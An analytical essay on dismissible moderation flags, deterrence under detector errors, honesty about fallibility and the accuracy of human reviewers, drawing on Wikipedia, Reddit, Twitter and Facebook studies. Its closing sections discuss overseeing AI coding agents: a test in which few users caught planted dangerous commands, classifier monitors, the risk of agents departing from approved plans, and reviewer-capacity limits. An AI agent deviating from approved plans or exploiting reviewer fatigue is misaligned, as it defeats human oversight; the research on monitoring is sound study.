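These early figures come from too few edits to support much. Authors dismissed a flag in 63.8% of the desktop edits and 39% of the mobile ones. Since the overall share was 57%, only about 35 of the 125 edits can have come from mobile, and a difference of two or three reverts would change the mobile result completely. The Foundation also reported that edits revised in response to the flag were reverted at almost half the control group's rate. Part of that difference must come from who chooses to revise, since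 authors who take advice from a pop-up are probably more careful to begin with.

Comparing edits that had one flag with edits that had several raises a similar problem. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, which sets out the design of the experiment, reports that others reverted 24.7% of the edits with several flags and 13.8% of those with one. A draft that sets off several flags probably has more wrong with it, so the difference doesn't show that additional flags make edits worse.

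The team decided not to make the detector more sensitive during the experiment, although the check had helped in 9% of edits in early results and a lower cutoff might have helped in more. This was sensible, because changing the model halfway through would have made the experiment hard to interpret. The benefits also might not have carried over to the additional flags, which would have had the lowest confidence scores, giving authors better grounds for dismissing them.

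The rules for judging Tone Check were stricter than those for Reference Check. The Foundation would pause if Tone Check failed to make newcomers' writing more neutral, even if it bothered nobody, or if completion fell by 20% or more. Reference Check's 24.3% fall in completion on mobile in 2024 would have exceeded that limit, had it existed then and applied to mobile users alone.

Tone Check seems to have passed its experiment. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Offer Tone Check as default-on feature at partner wikis* made the wider release conditional on the outcome. The Foundation then scheduled that release for the week of 23 March 2026, for all newcomers and less experienced editors on the three test sites, and later marked it as complete in its list of tasks, with a release to all Wikipedias still to come. The decision to release is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because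 it could have followed either a large fall in biased writing or a barely measurable one.

A third prompt, Paste Check, appears when newcomers paste in text that they probably didn't write, and asks them to consider whether they are violating someone's copyright. Wikipedia's Tech news reports that in research on 22 wikis, the share of edits that others reverted was 18% lower than in a control group. Paste Check also tags every edit in which it appears so that reviewers can find those edits. Reviewers who look harder at tagged edits will probably revert more of them, which would make the check look less effective than it is.

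### Reddit, Twitter and Meta

Reddit, a collection of discussion forums run by volunteer moderators, tested a similar prompt on a larger scale. The feature checks a post against a forum's own rules while the user is still writing it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, a randomized experiment with 97,616 users in 33 forums over 63 days.

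Users with the feature made more posts that were still up after 72 hours, and moderators had fewer reports to review. Other members also engaged more with the posts. The feature had no effect on how active users were afterwards, so there is no sign that it drove people away. These results are better than Reference Check's on desktop, where the number of lasting edits fell slightly. One reason may be that users can fix many forum rule violations in seconds, such as a missing tag in the title, whereas finding a source can take much longer.

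The Reddit experiment is less informative about checks that users can dismiss, because moderators chose what each rule did. Some rules only showed a message, some prevented the user from submitting the post, and some sent the post to a moderator for review. The results combine all three, and the rules that blocked posts may have produced much of the improvement.

The feature worked about equally well for newcomers and established members. Newcomers should have gained more if prompts helped only by telling people about rules they didn't know. Established members may forget rules or never have read them, and a timely reminder could help them just as much.

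When a user was about to post a reply that a model scored as offensive, Twitter asked whether they wanted to reconsider, but they could still send it unchanged. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, compared users who could get these prompts with a randomly chosen control group who could not. Users sent the reply unchanged after 69% of prompts, revised it after 22% and dropped it after 9%.

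Users in the prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those in the control group, a much smaller overall effect than those responses suggest. The gap between 31% and 6% is a good reason to distrust counts of how many people react to a flag, because some people revise or abandon a reply without any prompt, and revised replies are often still offensive.

The 6% included some changes beyond the flagged replies. Prompted users later wrote fewer offensive tweets, and their tweets drew fewer offensive replies. This suggests that a dismissible prompt can have a modest lasting effect. Some users may also have learned which words triggered the prompt and avoided them, which would register as an improvement on any detector that relies on the same words.

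Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published a larger figure, with less supporting evidence. In 2023 it began telling users when its software flagged something they had posted as possibly breaking the rules, and let them delete it themselves. Over twelve weeks it sent notices about more than 100 million pieces of content, and users deleted the content more than 20% of the time.

Meta reported no control group, so it isn't clear how many of those posts users would have deleted anyway. The count also combines people who had broken a rule with people who hadn't. If half of the notices were correct, a deletion rate of 20% could mean that 40% of the rule-breakers deleted their posts and nobody else did. It could equally mean that 20% of each group did, in which case half of the deleted posts were harmless. These possibilities call for opposite decisions about the cutoff, because the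 case for flagging doubtful posts depends on innocent users mostly ignoring mistaken flags.

The experiments with control groups on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter don't settle this either, because they measure the total effect of a check on what people publish. None of them reviewed a sample of flags by hand to compare how often users complied with correct and mistaken ones. A site that wanted to choose its cutoff by the method described earlier would still have to collect those figures itself.

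The Wikipedia results suggest that the earlier calculation overestimated the harm to innocent users who comply. In that calculation, complying meant giving up a harmless action, but Reference Check and Tone Check prompt people to improve an edit. Someone who adds a source to a sentence that didn't strictly need one loses a few minutes and makes the article slightly better. When a flag prompts a change that is useful even if the flag is wrong, false positives do less harm, and designers can tolerate more of them.

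### Deletion and hiding on Facebook

All of these checks leave the decision to the user. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied what happens when the software decides instead. They analysed 412 million Facebook comments that the company's systems had scored for how likely they were to break the rules. Comments that scored above one cutoff could be deleted automatically. A separate cutoff applied to hiding, which leaves a comment on the site but makes it less visible.

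Facebook did not assign deletions at random, so the researchers compared comments that scored just above a cutoff with comments that scored just below it. The two groups should be alike in most respects, but comments above the cutoff are much more likely to be deleted. If the people who wrote them then behave differently, the deletion is probably the cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, can be nearly as convincing as a randomized experiment for comments close to the cutoff, but it provides no information about comments far above it, such as open threats.

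People whose comments were deleted broke the rules less often afterward. They also commented less, but that effect faded sooner, so deletion seems to have discouraged violations more than participation. In threads of 20 comments or fewer, other people also broke the rules less often after a deletion. They had not been punished, so this was probably because they no longer had a provocative comment to answer. Hiding comments had small effects that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

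The Wikipedia experiments are strong evidence that a check can improve people's behavior even when ignoring it has no consequences. Many newcomers who saw Reference Check found a source, although they could have declined.

The Facebook study also doesn't test a warning, which would give users a chance to reconsider before posting. Deletion and hiding both happen afterward. Hiding may have failed because it was too mild, or because users didn't notice it and so were unlikely to learn from it. A warning shown before posting is also mild, but it is harder to miss.

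Newcomers who ignored Wikipedia's checks also risked losing their work. Without Reference Check, other editors reverted 43.6% of the relevant mobile edits within two days. The prompt warned newcomers about a problem that reviewers would otherwise have pointed out by undoing the edit.

Whether people follow a check probably depends more on what they know and want than on whether they can dismiss it. Most newcomers who leave out a source don't intend to break a rule, and many will add a source if asked. Someone who writes an insulting reply usually knows it is insulting. That would explain why a prompt roughly doubled the share of sourced edits on eleven Wikipedias but reduced offensive tweets by only 6%, although the two experiments measured such different things that the comparison is loose. Deletion or some other response after the fact may be the only thing that works on people who know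 the rule and don't care.

No experiment described here varied the consequences of overriding a flag while keeping the flag the same, which would directly test how much the consequences matter. A forum could do this with little effort by showing every user the same flag and the same button for posting anyway, and telling a random half of them, truthfully, that a moderator reads every comment posted despite a flag. If that sentence made rule-breakers back down much more often and left everyone else's overrides unchanged, the moderators' time would be well spent. If it mainly scared people into deleting harmless comments, the forum would do better to leave the sentence out and have moderators review comments without announcing it.

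## What changes when users are told the system makes mistakes

If a site lets users override its flags, telling them that the flags are sometimes wrong might weaken the rule, because people who break it could hope to be taken for users who were flagged by mistake. It might also make users more patient with the system's obvious mistakes. Economists and legal philosophers have mostly studied the first possibility, and psychologists the second.

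### Deterrence when the detector errs

In the economic model of law enforcement, people break a rule when they gain more by breaking it than by obeying it. The economist Ivan Png extended the model in 1986 to include mistakes in enforcement, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain the result in *law, public enforcement of*.

Let g be what a person gains by breaking the rule and f the penalty. The authorities examine the person's conduct with probability p. They then wrongly clear a guilty person with probability ε_A, or wrongly punish an innocent one with probability ε_C. Breaking the rule has an expected penalty of p(1 − ε_A)f. Obeying it has an expected penalty of pε_C f, because the authorities sometimes punish obedient people too. The person obeys if the gain is smaller than the difference between the two:

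g < p(1 − ε_A − ε_C)f

Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because it reduces the benefit of obeying. If the innocent and the guilty faced the same chance of punishment, obeying would not lower anyone's risk, and even a severe penalty would deter nobody.

The detector in the earlier worked example flags 90% of violations and 5% of innocent actions. Suppose a forum uses it to suspend people automatically, and a suspension does a user 100 units of harm. The expected penalty is then 90 for a violation and 5 for an innocent action, so the threat of suspension deters anyone who would gain less than 85 from breaking the rule. That figure falls to 75 if the detector either misses ten more of every hundred violations or wrongly flags ten more of every hundred innocent actions.

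The two errors are equal only in their effect on deterrence. If 100 of 10,000 actions break the rule, the first change lets ten more violations go unpunished, while the second punishes 990 more innocent actions. Polinsky and Shavell add that mistaken punishment discourages people from taking part in useful activities at all. They also cite work by Craswell and Calfee on people who take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. On a forum, such people might write only bland comments.

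Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the model on 192 students in Milan. In the basic version, each student had €10 and decided whether to take €10 from another student. The fine was also €10 and thieves kept what they had taken, so with perfect enforcement a thief ended up with as much as an honest student, and 29.2% stole. When thieves had a 50% chance of escaping the fine, 81.3% stole. When every thief was fined but honest students also had a 50% chance of being fined, 86.5% stole. With a 25% chance of each error, 77.1% stole.

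Those results come from a first study, in which 48 students made all of these decisions. In the second, 144 students made one decision each, and the gap between the two errors was wider, with 75.0% stealing when thieves could escape and 91.7% when honest students could be fined. Risk aversion could explain this, because wrongful fines could leave an honest student with nothing, and the first few euros matter most. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this by changing the starting amounts. Among students who began with nothing, 94.4% stole when thieves could escape, close to the earlier 91.7%. Among those who began with €20, 77.8% stole when honest students could be fined, close to the earlier 75.0%. Once the stakes matched, the type of error made almost no difference, so the students don't seem to have stolen out of resentment at unfair fines.

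The experiment is good evidence that wrongful punishment can undo deterrence, but its design makes the effect look large. With either type of error, students who stole could end up with more money than if they had been honest, and never with less, so conscience was the only reason not to steal. According to the formula, a fine above €20 would have made theft lose money on average again. Where the penalty is well above the gain, an error rate of a few percentage points should change far fewer decisions.

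### When a false flag carries no penalty

Letting users override the check removes most of the wrongful punishment from this calculation, as long as the penalty depends on a reviewer's decision and not on the flag. The table uses the same detector and penalty of 100. In the last four rows, everyone who sees a flag overrides it.

| Arrangement | Expected penalty for a violation | Expected penalty for an innocent action | Gain below which people obey |
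|---|---|---|---|
| The forum punishes every flagged action | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| The same, with 10 points more missed violations | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| The same, with 10 points more false positives | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| A reviewer judges every override correctly | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| A reviewer judges every override and is wrong 10% of the time | 81 | 0.5 | 80.5 |
| A reviewer judges every override correctly but excuses a third of violators | 60 | 0 | 60 |
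| A reviewer judges only half of the overrides, correctly | 45 | 0 | 45 |

With a perfect reviewer, the detector's false positive rate doesn't affect deterrence. The rate could rise from 5% to 15% and the figure would still be 90, because innocent users would override the additional flags and the reviewer would clear them. On this model, the forum loses nothing by admitting that its detector makes mistakes. But users must believe that someone will read the overrides and can tell a violation from a false alarm.

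Telling users that flags are sometimes wrong gives violators an excuse, because they can claim they thought their own flag was a mistake. If the reviewer accepts this excuse from a third of violators, the figure falls to 60. The forum can make the excuse harder to use by asking for a short reason before the comment goes up, since a reviewer has less reason to believe someone who couldn't think of an objection at the time. But leaving half of the overrides unread weakens deterrence even more than accepting these excuses does.

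The table also assumes that violators go ahead after a flag. A violator can instead avoid any risk of a penalty by submitting an insult and withdrawing it if it is flagged. One time in ten, no flag appears and the insult is posted. The forum still stops as many of this user's insults as a hard block with the same detector would, but the threat of punishment doesn't discourage the attempts. Users can also reword an insult until the detector misses it, which is a problem for hard blocks too.

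A forum that publicizes its false positives probably gives up little deterrence. Ehrlich, whom Rizzolli and Stanca cite, observed that punishing an innocent person may deter others if they assume the person was guilty, which is an economic argument for keeping quiet about errors. But usually only the author sees a forum's flag, and an innocent author already knows that it is wrong.

### Rules that look stricter than they are

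The economic model assumes that people calculate what they can get away with. A different argument for keeping quiet concerns people who want to do the right thing but judge badly. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* (Alexander and Sherwin, 1994) starts from the fact that any useful rule is too broad. A rule that drivers must stop at an intersection will sometimes make a driver stop on an empty road, where stopping does no good. The authorities may still be right to adopt it, because drivers don't know how heavy the traffic usually is, overestimate how much their own hurry matters, and can't be sure that others will stop.

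If the authorities announced that the rule was only a well-informed opinion about safe driving, a sensible driver would have to decide at each intersection whether to follow it. Some would rightly drive through, but more might do so wrongly, and the errors the rule was meant to prevent would return. The rule works best if drivers treat it as what Alexander and Sherwin call a "serious rule", one that gives the right answer in every case it covers. Since no rule does, they conclude that rule-makers in a sense "lie" to the people they govern. They use the word loosely, and add that in practice nobody deliberately orchestrates the deception, which is closer to half-conscious self-deception.

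An automated check doesn't flag exactly the cases that break the rule. A site can admit this and still present the rule as serious, so that only the flag is treated as advice.

Treating the flag as advice is less risky than treating the stop rule as advice, because an editor who blanks a page usually has more information about the reason than the filter does, while a driver knows less about traffic than the authorities do. The argument about bias still applies, though, because people who have just written an angry comment are poor judges of whether it is insulting. A reminder that the system makes mistakes gives them a reason to trust their own judgement.

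In the worked example, a violation does 10 units of harm and stopping an innocent action does 1. If users believed the flags were infallible and all obeyed, the original detector would prevent 90 violations and stop 495 innocent actions, for a net benefit of 405. If users are told that flags can be wrong, and 70% of violators and 20% of innocent users obey, the net benefit is 531. Pretending that the flags are infallible is better only if honesty pushes violators' compliance below 56%. The stricter cutoff that suited the hard block produces only 122 false positives, and honesty is then worse unless about 87% of violators comply. The case for pretending is therefore strongest when the detector makes few false alarms and the claim of infallibility is closest to true. These figures leave out reading time, and they overstate the benefit of pretending because they assume that it fools everyone.

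*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) describes a subtler way to keep a rule strict. Conduct rules govern how the public should behave, and decision rules govern how officials should treat people who have broken conduct rules. Dan-Cohen imagines a society in which the public and the officials sit in separate soundproof rooms, so each group hears only its own rules. He calls this acoustic separation.

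Dan-Cohen's main example is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime because of a threat. Allowing the defence may lead people under pressure to give in too easily, but refusing it means judges must punish people for doing what the judges might have done themselves. Acoustic separation would avoid both problems, because the public would hear only "do not steal" while judges would hear that they should not punish theft under duress. Real societies have partial separation, because the public knows some legal doctrines much less well than officials do. Dan-Cohen thinks parts of criminal law make sense as ways of using this gap, but he stops short of endorsing them.

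A forum could copy the arrangement by telling users "This comment breaks our rule against insults, please change it" and telling moderators to excuse anyone who overrode the flag in good faith. But the button for posting anyway would show users that the forum doesn't treat the flag as final. The forum could still keep quiet about the detector's error rates and how lenient its moderators are. Dan-Cohen notes that even in his imaginary society the public might guess the officials' rules from the pattern of their decisions. Forum users could easily do the same, because they can see which comments stay up and ask each other about warnings.

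Telling users "you may ignore this" has a close parallel in law. Juries can acquit a defendant who has clearly broken the law if they think a conviction would be unjust, but courts often don't tell them about this power. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, describes a federal court's reasoning that jurors would use the power too often if judges mentioned it. The court compared this to a speed limit. If the limit is 65 miles per hour, people may drive at 75 but not at 95, whereas with no limit each driver would choose their own speed. The court had no measurements to support this prediction. It also concerned a power to set the law aside, whereas users who override a false flag are following the rule.

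### Honesty and discovery

One objection is that all of this is dishonest. Alexander and Sherwin compare it to "esoteric government", in which people don't fully understand the system that governs them, and they see it as a moral problem for any society that values openness. The objection is especially strong for flags because users act on them at once. A site that falsely claims its filter is certain harms anyone who drops a truthful edit as a result. Dan-Cohen's duress example is easier to defend in one respect, since nobody complains when a court turns out to be more merciful than expected. But it also has a hidden victim, the person who resists a threat, suffers for it, and never learns that the court would have forgiven them for giving in.

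Gilbert writes about rules that deliberately demand more than the rule-maker wants, such as a speed limit of 45 meant to make people drive at 55. He points out that these rules fail with people who obey them to the letter and drive at 45, but he suspects that such people are rare and that driving too slowly does little harm. Neither point is very reassuring for a wiki, because the people most likely to obey a false flag are conscientious newcomers whom the community would like to keep.

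The other objection is that people find out about the deception. In one of Gilbert's examples, a government caps a factory's pollution at 50 units but would be content with 60. If the factory believes the government really wants 50, it emits 55, because it expects the government to enforce the cap against anything higher. If the factory learns that the government would be content with 60, it emits 70, because it realizes that a government that dislikes its own cap won't pay to enforce it. Gilbert concludes that deceptive rules do better than honest ones while the deception lasts and worse once it fails.

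If a site where most flags are false claimed that its flags were always right, innocent users would stop believing it at their first false alarm. Violators might believe it for longer, because most of the flags they see are correct, and this is the best practical argument for pretending the system makes no mistakes. But users talk to each other, and a site caught exaggerating would have trouble getting anyone to believe its next warning. Sherwin (1999), in *Legal Rules and Social Reform*, also doubts that deception or sanctions can be fully effective. She argues that law depends heavily on a habit of obedience, which rule-makers can break by straying too far from what people already do and believe. Flags that look absurd to the people who receive them probably weaken the same habit.

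### Trust after a visible mistake

Psychologists distinguish between how much people trust a system and how much they should. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude that guides, but doesn't completely determine, whether people rely on a machine. A survey question can measure this attitude, but whether the trust is appropriate depends on the machine's accuracy.

The detector in the worked example is usually wrong when it flags something and almost always right when it doesn't, so a single rating can hide how much a user trusts each kind of result. A user who rates the system seven out of ten might trust the flags far too much, doubt the system for no reason when it flags nothing, or both, so a change that raises the rating to eight isn't necessarily an improvement.

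*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a way to infer trust from behaviour. People looking for something act once the evidence passes a certain cutoff. If they trust a warning system, they lower that cutoff after an alarm and raise it when the system is silent. The wider the gap between the two cutoffs, the more weight they give to the system. A researcher can compare each cutoff with the one that would give the best results to find out whether people trust the system's alarms, or its silence, too much or too little.

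*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who got the explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more.

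This is the most direct evidence that admitting fallibility can help a check keep people's trust. It supports explaining why errors happen, rather than just giving a general disclaimer such as "this system may be wrong". It doesn't show that people ended up with the right amount of trust. Explaining why a system fails doesn't show how often it fails, so it could make people forgive a bad detector as readily as a good one. Designers want users to be more forgiving of a good detector, but if a detector is wrong five times out of six, users are right to doubt its flags.

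An automated aid's failures also change users' trust more than its successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found this in an experiment with 75 people, who memorized images and then took 40 tests in which they had to pick out an image they had seen. They answered alone, received an automated recommendation, and answered again. Rule enforcement makes the effect worse because, unlike in the experiment, users notice only some of the detector's errors. They notice when it wrongly flags their own comment, but they rarely learn about the violations it misses in other people's. They may therefore think that the system mostly harasses innocent people.

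A warning about a particular case is more useful than a warning about the system in general. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) paired people with a simulated robot that had to cross a grid. Some saw reports, based on the robot's actual abilities, of how well it was likely to do, and others saw none. Those who saw the reports failed significantly less often. The amount of control people took also corresponded to the reports. A forum could do the equivalent by showing that one flag is nearly certain and another is a guess. That requires scores that are accurate as probabilities, which many detectors don't provide.

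Giving people some control over an imperfect system also makes them more willing to use it. People often abandon an algorithm once they learn that it is imperfect, even if it is better than they are. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid participants for accurate forecasts and had them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. This was true even when they could make only very small changes, which suggests that they wanted some control but didn't much mind how little.

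Unlike these adjustments, an override rejects the flag completely. The participants also wanted accurate forecasts and could refuse the algorithm, whereas forum users can't opt out of the check and may not agree with its purpose. The closest match in rule enforcement is a check that lets users decide how to fix a problem. Authors can reword a sentence that Tone Check flags in their own way, or accept one flag and dismiss another. The forecasting result gives some reason to expect people to tolerate a fallible check better if they have such choices. A site might also be able to limit overrides without losing much goodwill, though nobody in these studies was trying to get around a rule.

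### How sites word the admission

Before releasing Tone Check to newcomers, Wikipedia's developers asked volunteers to look for ways to make it fail. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, one result was a change to the card that displays the flag, to show the feature's uncertainty more clearly and accurately. The experiment on Tone Check compared people who got the check with people who didn't, so it can't show what effect the new card had.

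Another label on the same feature seems to have been shown by mistake. In spring 2026, newcomers who chose a tone-revision task from their Wikipedia homepage saw the warning "Experimental edit check. For testing purposes only." because of a change to the software. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone tasks are warning users with "Experimental edit check"* (2026), the person who reported the problem thought the label was "(very likely) scaring our users", and developers removed it in April. No figures supported this worry, but it is reasonable. The label warned newcomers that something might be wrong without helping them decide what to do. They could take it to mean that the suggestion might be poor, that their edit might disappear, or that they had wandered into a part of the site meant for developers. "This suggestion may be wrong, so change the sentence only if you agree"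 would have been much more useful while still acknowledging that the system makes mistakes.

Better wording can make a difference even without an admission of error. *Etiquette in Wikipedia* (Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk, 2012) tested the messages that newcomers received after an experienced editor undid their work with a tool called Huggle. For a month in late 2011, the tool chose at random between the standard first warning and three new versions. One was shorter and simpler. Another was friendlier, acknowledged that the newcomer meant well, and left out the instructions that linked to policy pages. The third was both shorter and friendlier. The researchers compared how many edits people made before the warning with how many they made in the three days after it.

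Among people with at least five earlier edits, activity fell less after the short version and the version that was both short and friendly. The result for the friendly version alone is unclear, because the published p-value of 0.135 doesn't match the coefficient and standard error printed next to it, which imply a value below 0.01.

These results have other weaknesses. Each group had between 26 and 44 people. The researchers chose the three-day period after seeing that it often gave the largest effect. They excluded anyone whom administrators later blocked, although the wording of the warnings could have influenced who was blocked. They also counted edits without judging their quality. The trial is modest evidence that short, friendly warnings keep newcomers active, but it provides no evidence about admitting mistakes because the versions differed only in length and tone.

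None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of the sentence "you may ignore this". The trials on Wikipedia and Twitter compared a prompt with no prompt. Google's test of new wording for browser warnings kept the old layout, but the new text described the danger, not the chance of a false alarm. Dzindolet and colleagues explained errors to people who had no rule to break. In the chemical plant experiments, Manzey and colleagues told everyone the alarm's exact error rates, so they had no uninformed group for comparison. These experiments therefore don't show how many violators the sentence would embolden, or how many innocent users it would save from deleting something harmless.

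A site could test this by adding the sentence to the flags that a random half of its users see. Detecting a fall in violators' compliance from 70% to 60% would take about 350 correct flags in each group, or about 2,300 flags in total per group at a precision of 15.4%. The hard part is that people would have to judge by hand which flags were correct, without knowing which message the user had seen. A large forum could manage this in a few weeks, but a small one probably couldn't.

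### Labels that authors can dispute

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for people in the effective altruism movement, displays labels that reflect its doubts about a detector. It used to ask authors to disclose whether AI had written part of a post. Some authors disclosed uses they didn't need to, and others published barely edited AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. One commenter thought the site's default warning box was scaring people into disclosing every use of AI, the kind of excessive precaution Craswell and Calfee describe.

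Since 3 July 2026, the forum has run posts through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and labelled them automatically. A post gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" and "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators had found Pangram remarkably accurate, but they chose broad bands over exact scores so that the policy wouldn't depend on perfect accuracy. They also set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label.

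Broad bands are a sensible way to avoid false precision. If a post were labelled "63% AI-written", people would argue about whether the true figure was 55%, though that difference would rarely change the post's band. A small error can still put a post near a boundary in the wrong band, and readers can't tell from the label which posts those are. The lenient boundaries protect authors, but readers who haven't read the policy may assume that an unlabelled post is entirely human work.

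Authors can only partly override the forum's system. They can publish regardless of what the detector finds, but they can't remove the label themselves. They can see it on a draft before publishing and dispute it by writing to the moderators or reporting their own post with an explanation. A wrong label could put readers off, since one commenter wrote that they probably wouldn't read a post if AI had written half the words.

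The right to dispute a decision has little effect on deterrence. Suppose again that a site punishes every flagged action, so that the threat deters people who would gain less than 85. If appeals cleared every innocent user, that threshold would rise to 90. If they also let off 5 of every 100 violators, it would fall back to 85. Among 10,000 actions, such a system would spare 495 innocent people and 5 guilty ones and leave deterrence unchanged. The main reason to allow appeals is therefore to protect people whom the site would otherwise punish by mistake.

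That benefit depends on innocent people appealing. An author who sees a wrong label may instead reword the post until the label disappears, which the draft preview makes easy. An author who did use AI can do the same. The forum would then have fewer disputes and fewer labels, but nobody could tell from either number whether the labels had become more accurate.

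## How well the human who decides last performs

Appeals and overrides protect innocent users only if the person who settles them can tell a false flag from a correct one. The deterrence calculation is based on this person being right at least 90% of the time, which is optimistic. People's accuracy depends heavily on when they decide, what they can see, and how many other cases they must judge.

### Who decides, and when

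| Who decides | Time available | Information needed | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, at once | Seconds | The rule, and the reason for the flag | None |
| A reviewer, before the action | As long as the user can wait | The action, its context and the user's explanation | Someone on duty whenever users are active |
| A reviewer, afterwards from a log | Until the harm becomes hard to undo | The same, as it stood when the user acted | Enough people to keep up on average |

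Letting the user decide takes the fewest resources, but it works badly with people who know the rule and don't care about it. An impartial person can prevent harm, rather than repair it afterward, only by reviewing the action before it happens.

In the earlier worked example, the detector flags 585 of 10,000 actions. If each review takes two minutes, checking every flag before the action takes 19.5 hours. If users can override flags and reviewers check only the overrides afterwards, the 423 cases take about 14 hours. The timing of the reviews matters more than the total hours, because reviewers can check a log during working hours, but a queue that holds up people's actions needs a reviewer on duty day and night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes more than four people with 40-hour jobs.

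Reviewers also need enough information. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) is a survey of 110 Reddit moderators, who together oversee more than 400 forums, on how they use the "modqueue", the list of posts and comments waiting for review. Some worked through the queue as a daily checklist, and others used it to spot patterns across the whole community. Many found that the queue didn't tell them enough to decide a case. They also had trouble coordinating reviews and relied on tools from outside Reddit. The survey didn't measure how accurate their decisions were, but moderators who lack information are probably guessing some of the time.

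In Reddit's Rules Hub, a large language model judges whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a rule that moderators wrote, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). For each rule, moderators can have the software send suspected violations to the queue, filter them or remove them. A queued post normally stays up while it waits, and a filtered post stays hidden until a moderator approves it. After a removal, no human makes a decision unless the author complains or a moderator reads the log.

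A forum could remove obvious spam automatically but only queue suspected insults. Moderators can also preview a rule on older posts before they switch it on, and Reddit, quoted by Social Media Today, promises logs that show how each rule is performing. Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities and began offering it to all new ones in August 2026. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit will not change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators. Reddit has published no figures on how often moderators disagree with the model's decisions.

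### A dangerous command among routine prompts

One measurement of human reviewers comes from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them, so the user acts as the reviewer. Unlike flags, these permission prompts appear for routine commands as well as suspicious ones.

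Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

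Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains part of the decline, and so does experience, since someone who has seen fifty harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. The testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may also have been less careful from the start, because people who approve without reading get through prompts faster.

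Testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so a destructive command could not have deleted anything of theirs. That probably made them less careful than a developer with a week of unsaved work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product.

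The comparison between 13.6% and 89% leaves out false positives, so a program that refused every command would score 100%. Ordinary users of Claude Code reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, they would have refused dangerous ones about 4.5 times as often, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.8. That would make them better than chance at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, but still poor at it.

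The testers would also have been a poor backup for the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of those it caught, so people apparently also found the commands that the classifier missed harder to catch. The testers approved 800 of the commands that the classifier blocked. Together, they and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

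### Prompts and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even someone who read every prompt would approve nearly all of them, and the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypassed permission prompts. Like drivers who switch off speed assistance, these users would miss the rare prompt that mattered.

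Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code writes before it starts work. Plans are easier to judge than commands because they come up less often and explain the agent's purpose, and the user knows best whether that purpose is right. Rejecting a plan also tends to produce a better one, whereas rejecting a command mid-task mostly delays the work.

Most people who reject a plan probably just want something done differently, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't show that people are thirteen times better at catching danger in plans. To find out whether they notice danger, researchers would have to plant a harmful step in some plans, as the vendor did with commands.

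Still, the figures suggest that people are most useful for decisions that depend on what someone wants or how much risk an organization will accept. Software can handle frequent technical questions, such as whether a command deletes files outside the project folder. Similarly, forum moderators could decide once whether members may post machine translations, instead of judging forty flagged translations separately.

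Approving an agent's plan doesn't make its later actions safe. The agent may depart from the plan, so something still has to compare its actions with what was approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

### How often to ask

If each question makes people worse at answering the next, a system that asks more often can be less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out for a monitor, an AI system that checks an agent's actions. The monitor gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a cutoff go ahead, and a human reviews the rest. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

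r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ counts the reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a danger drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

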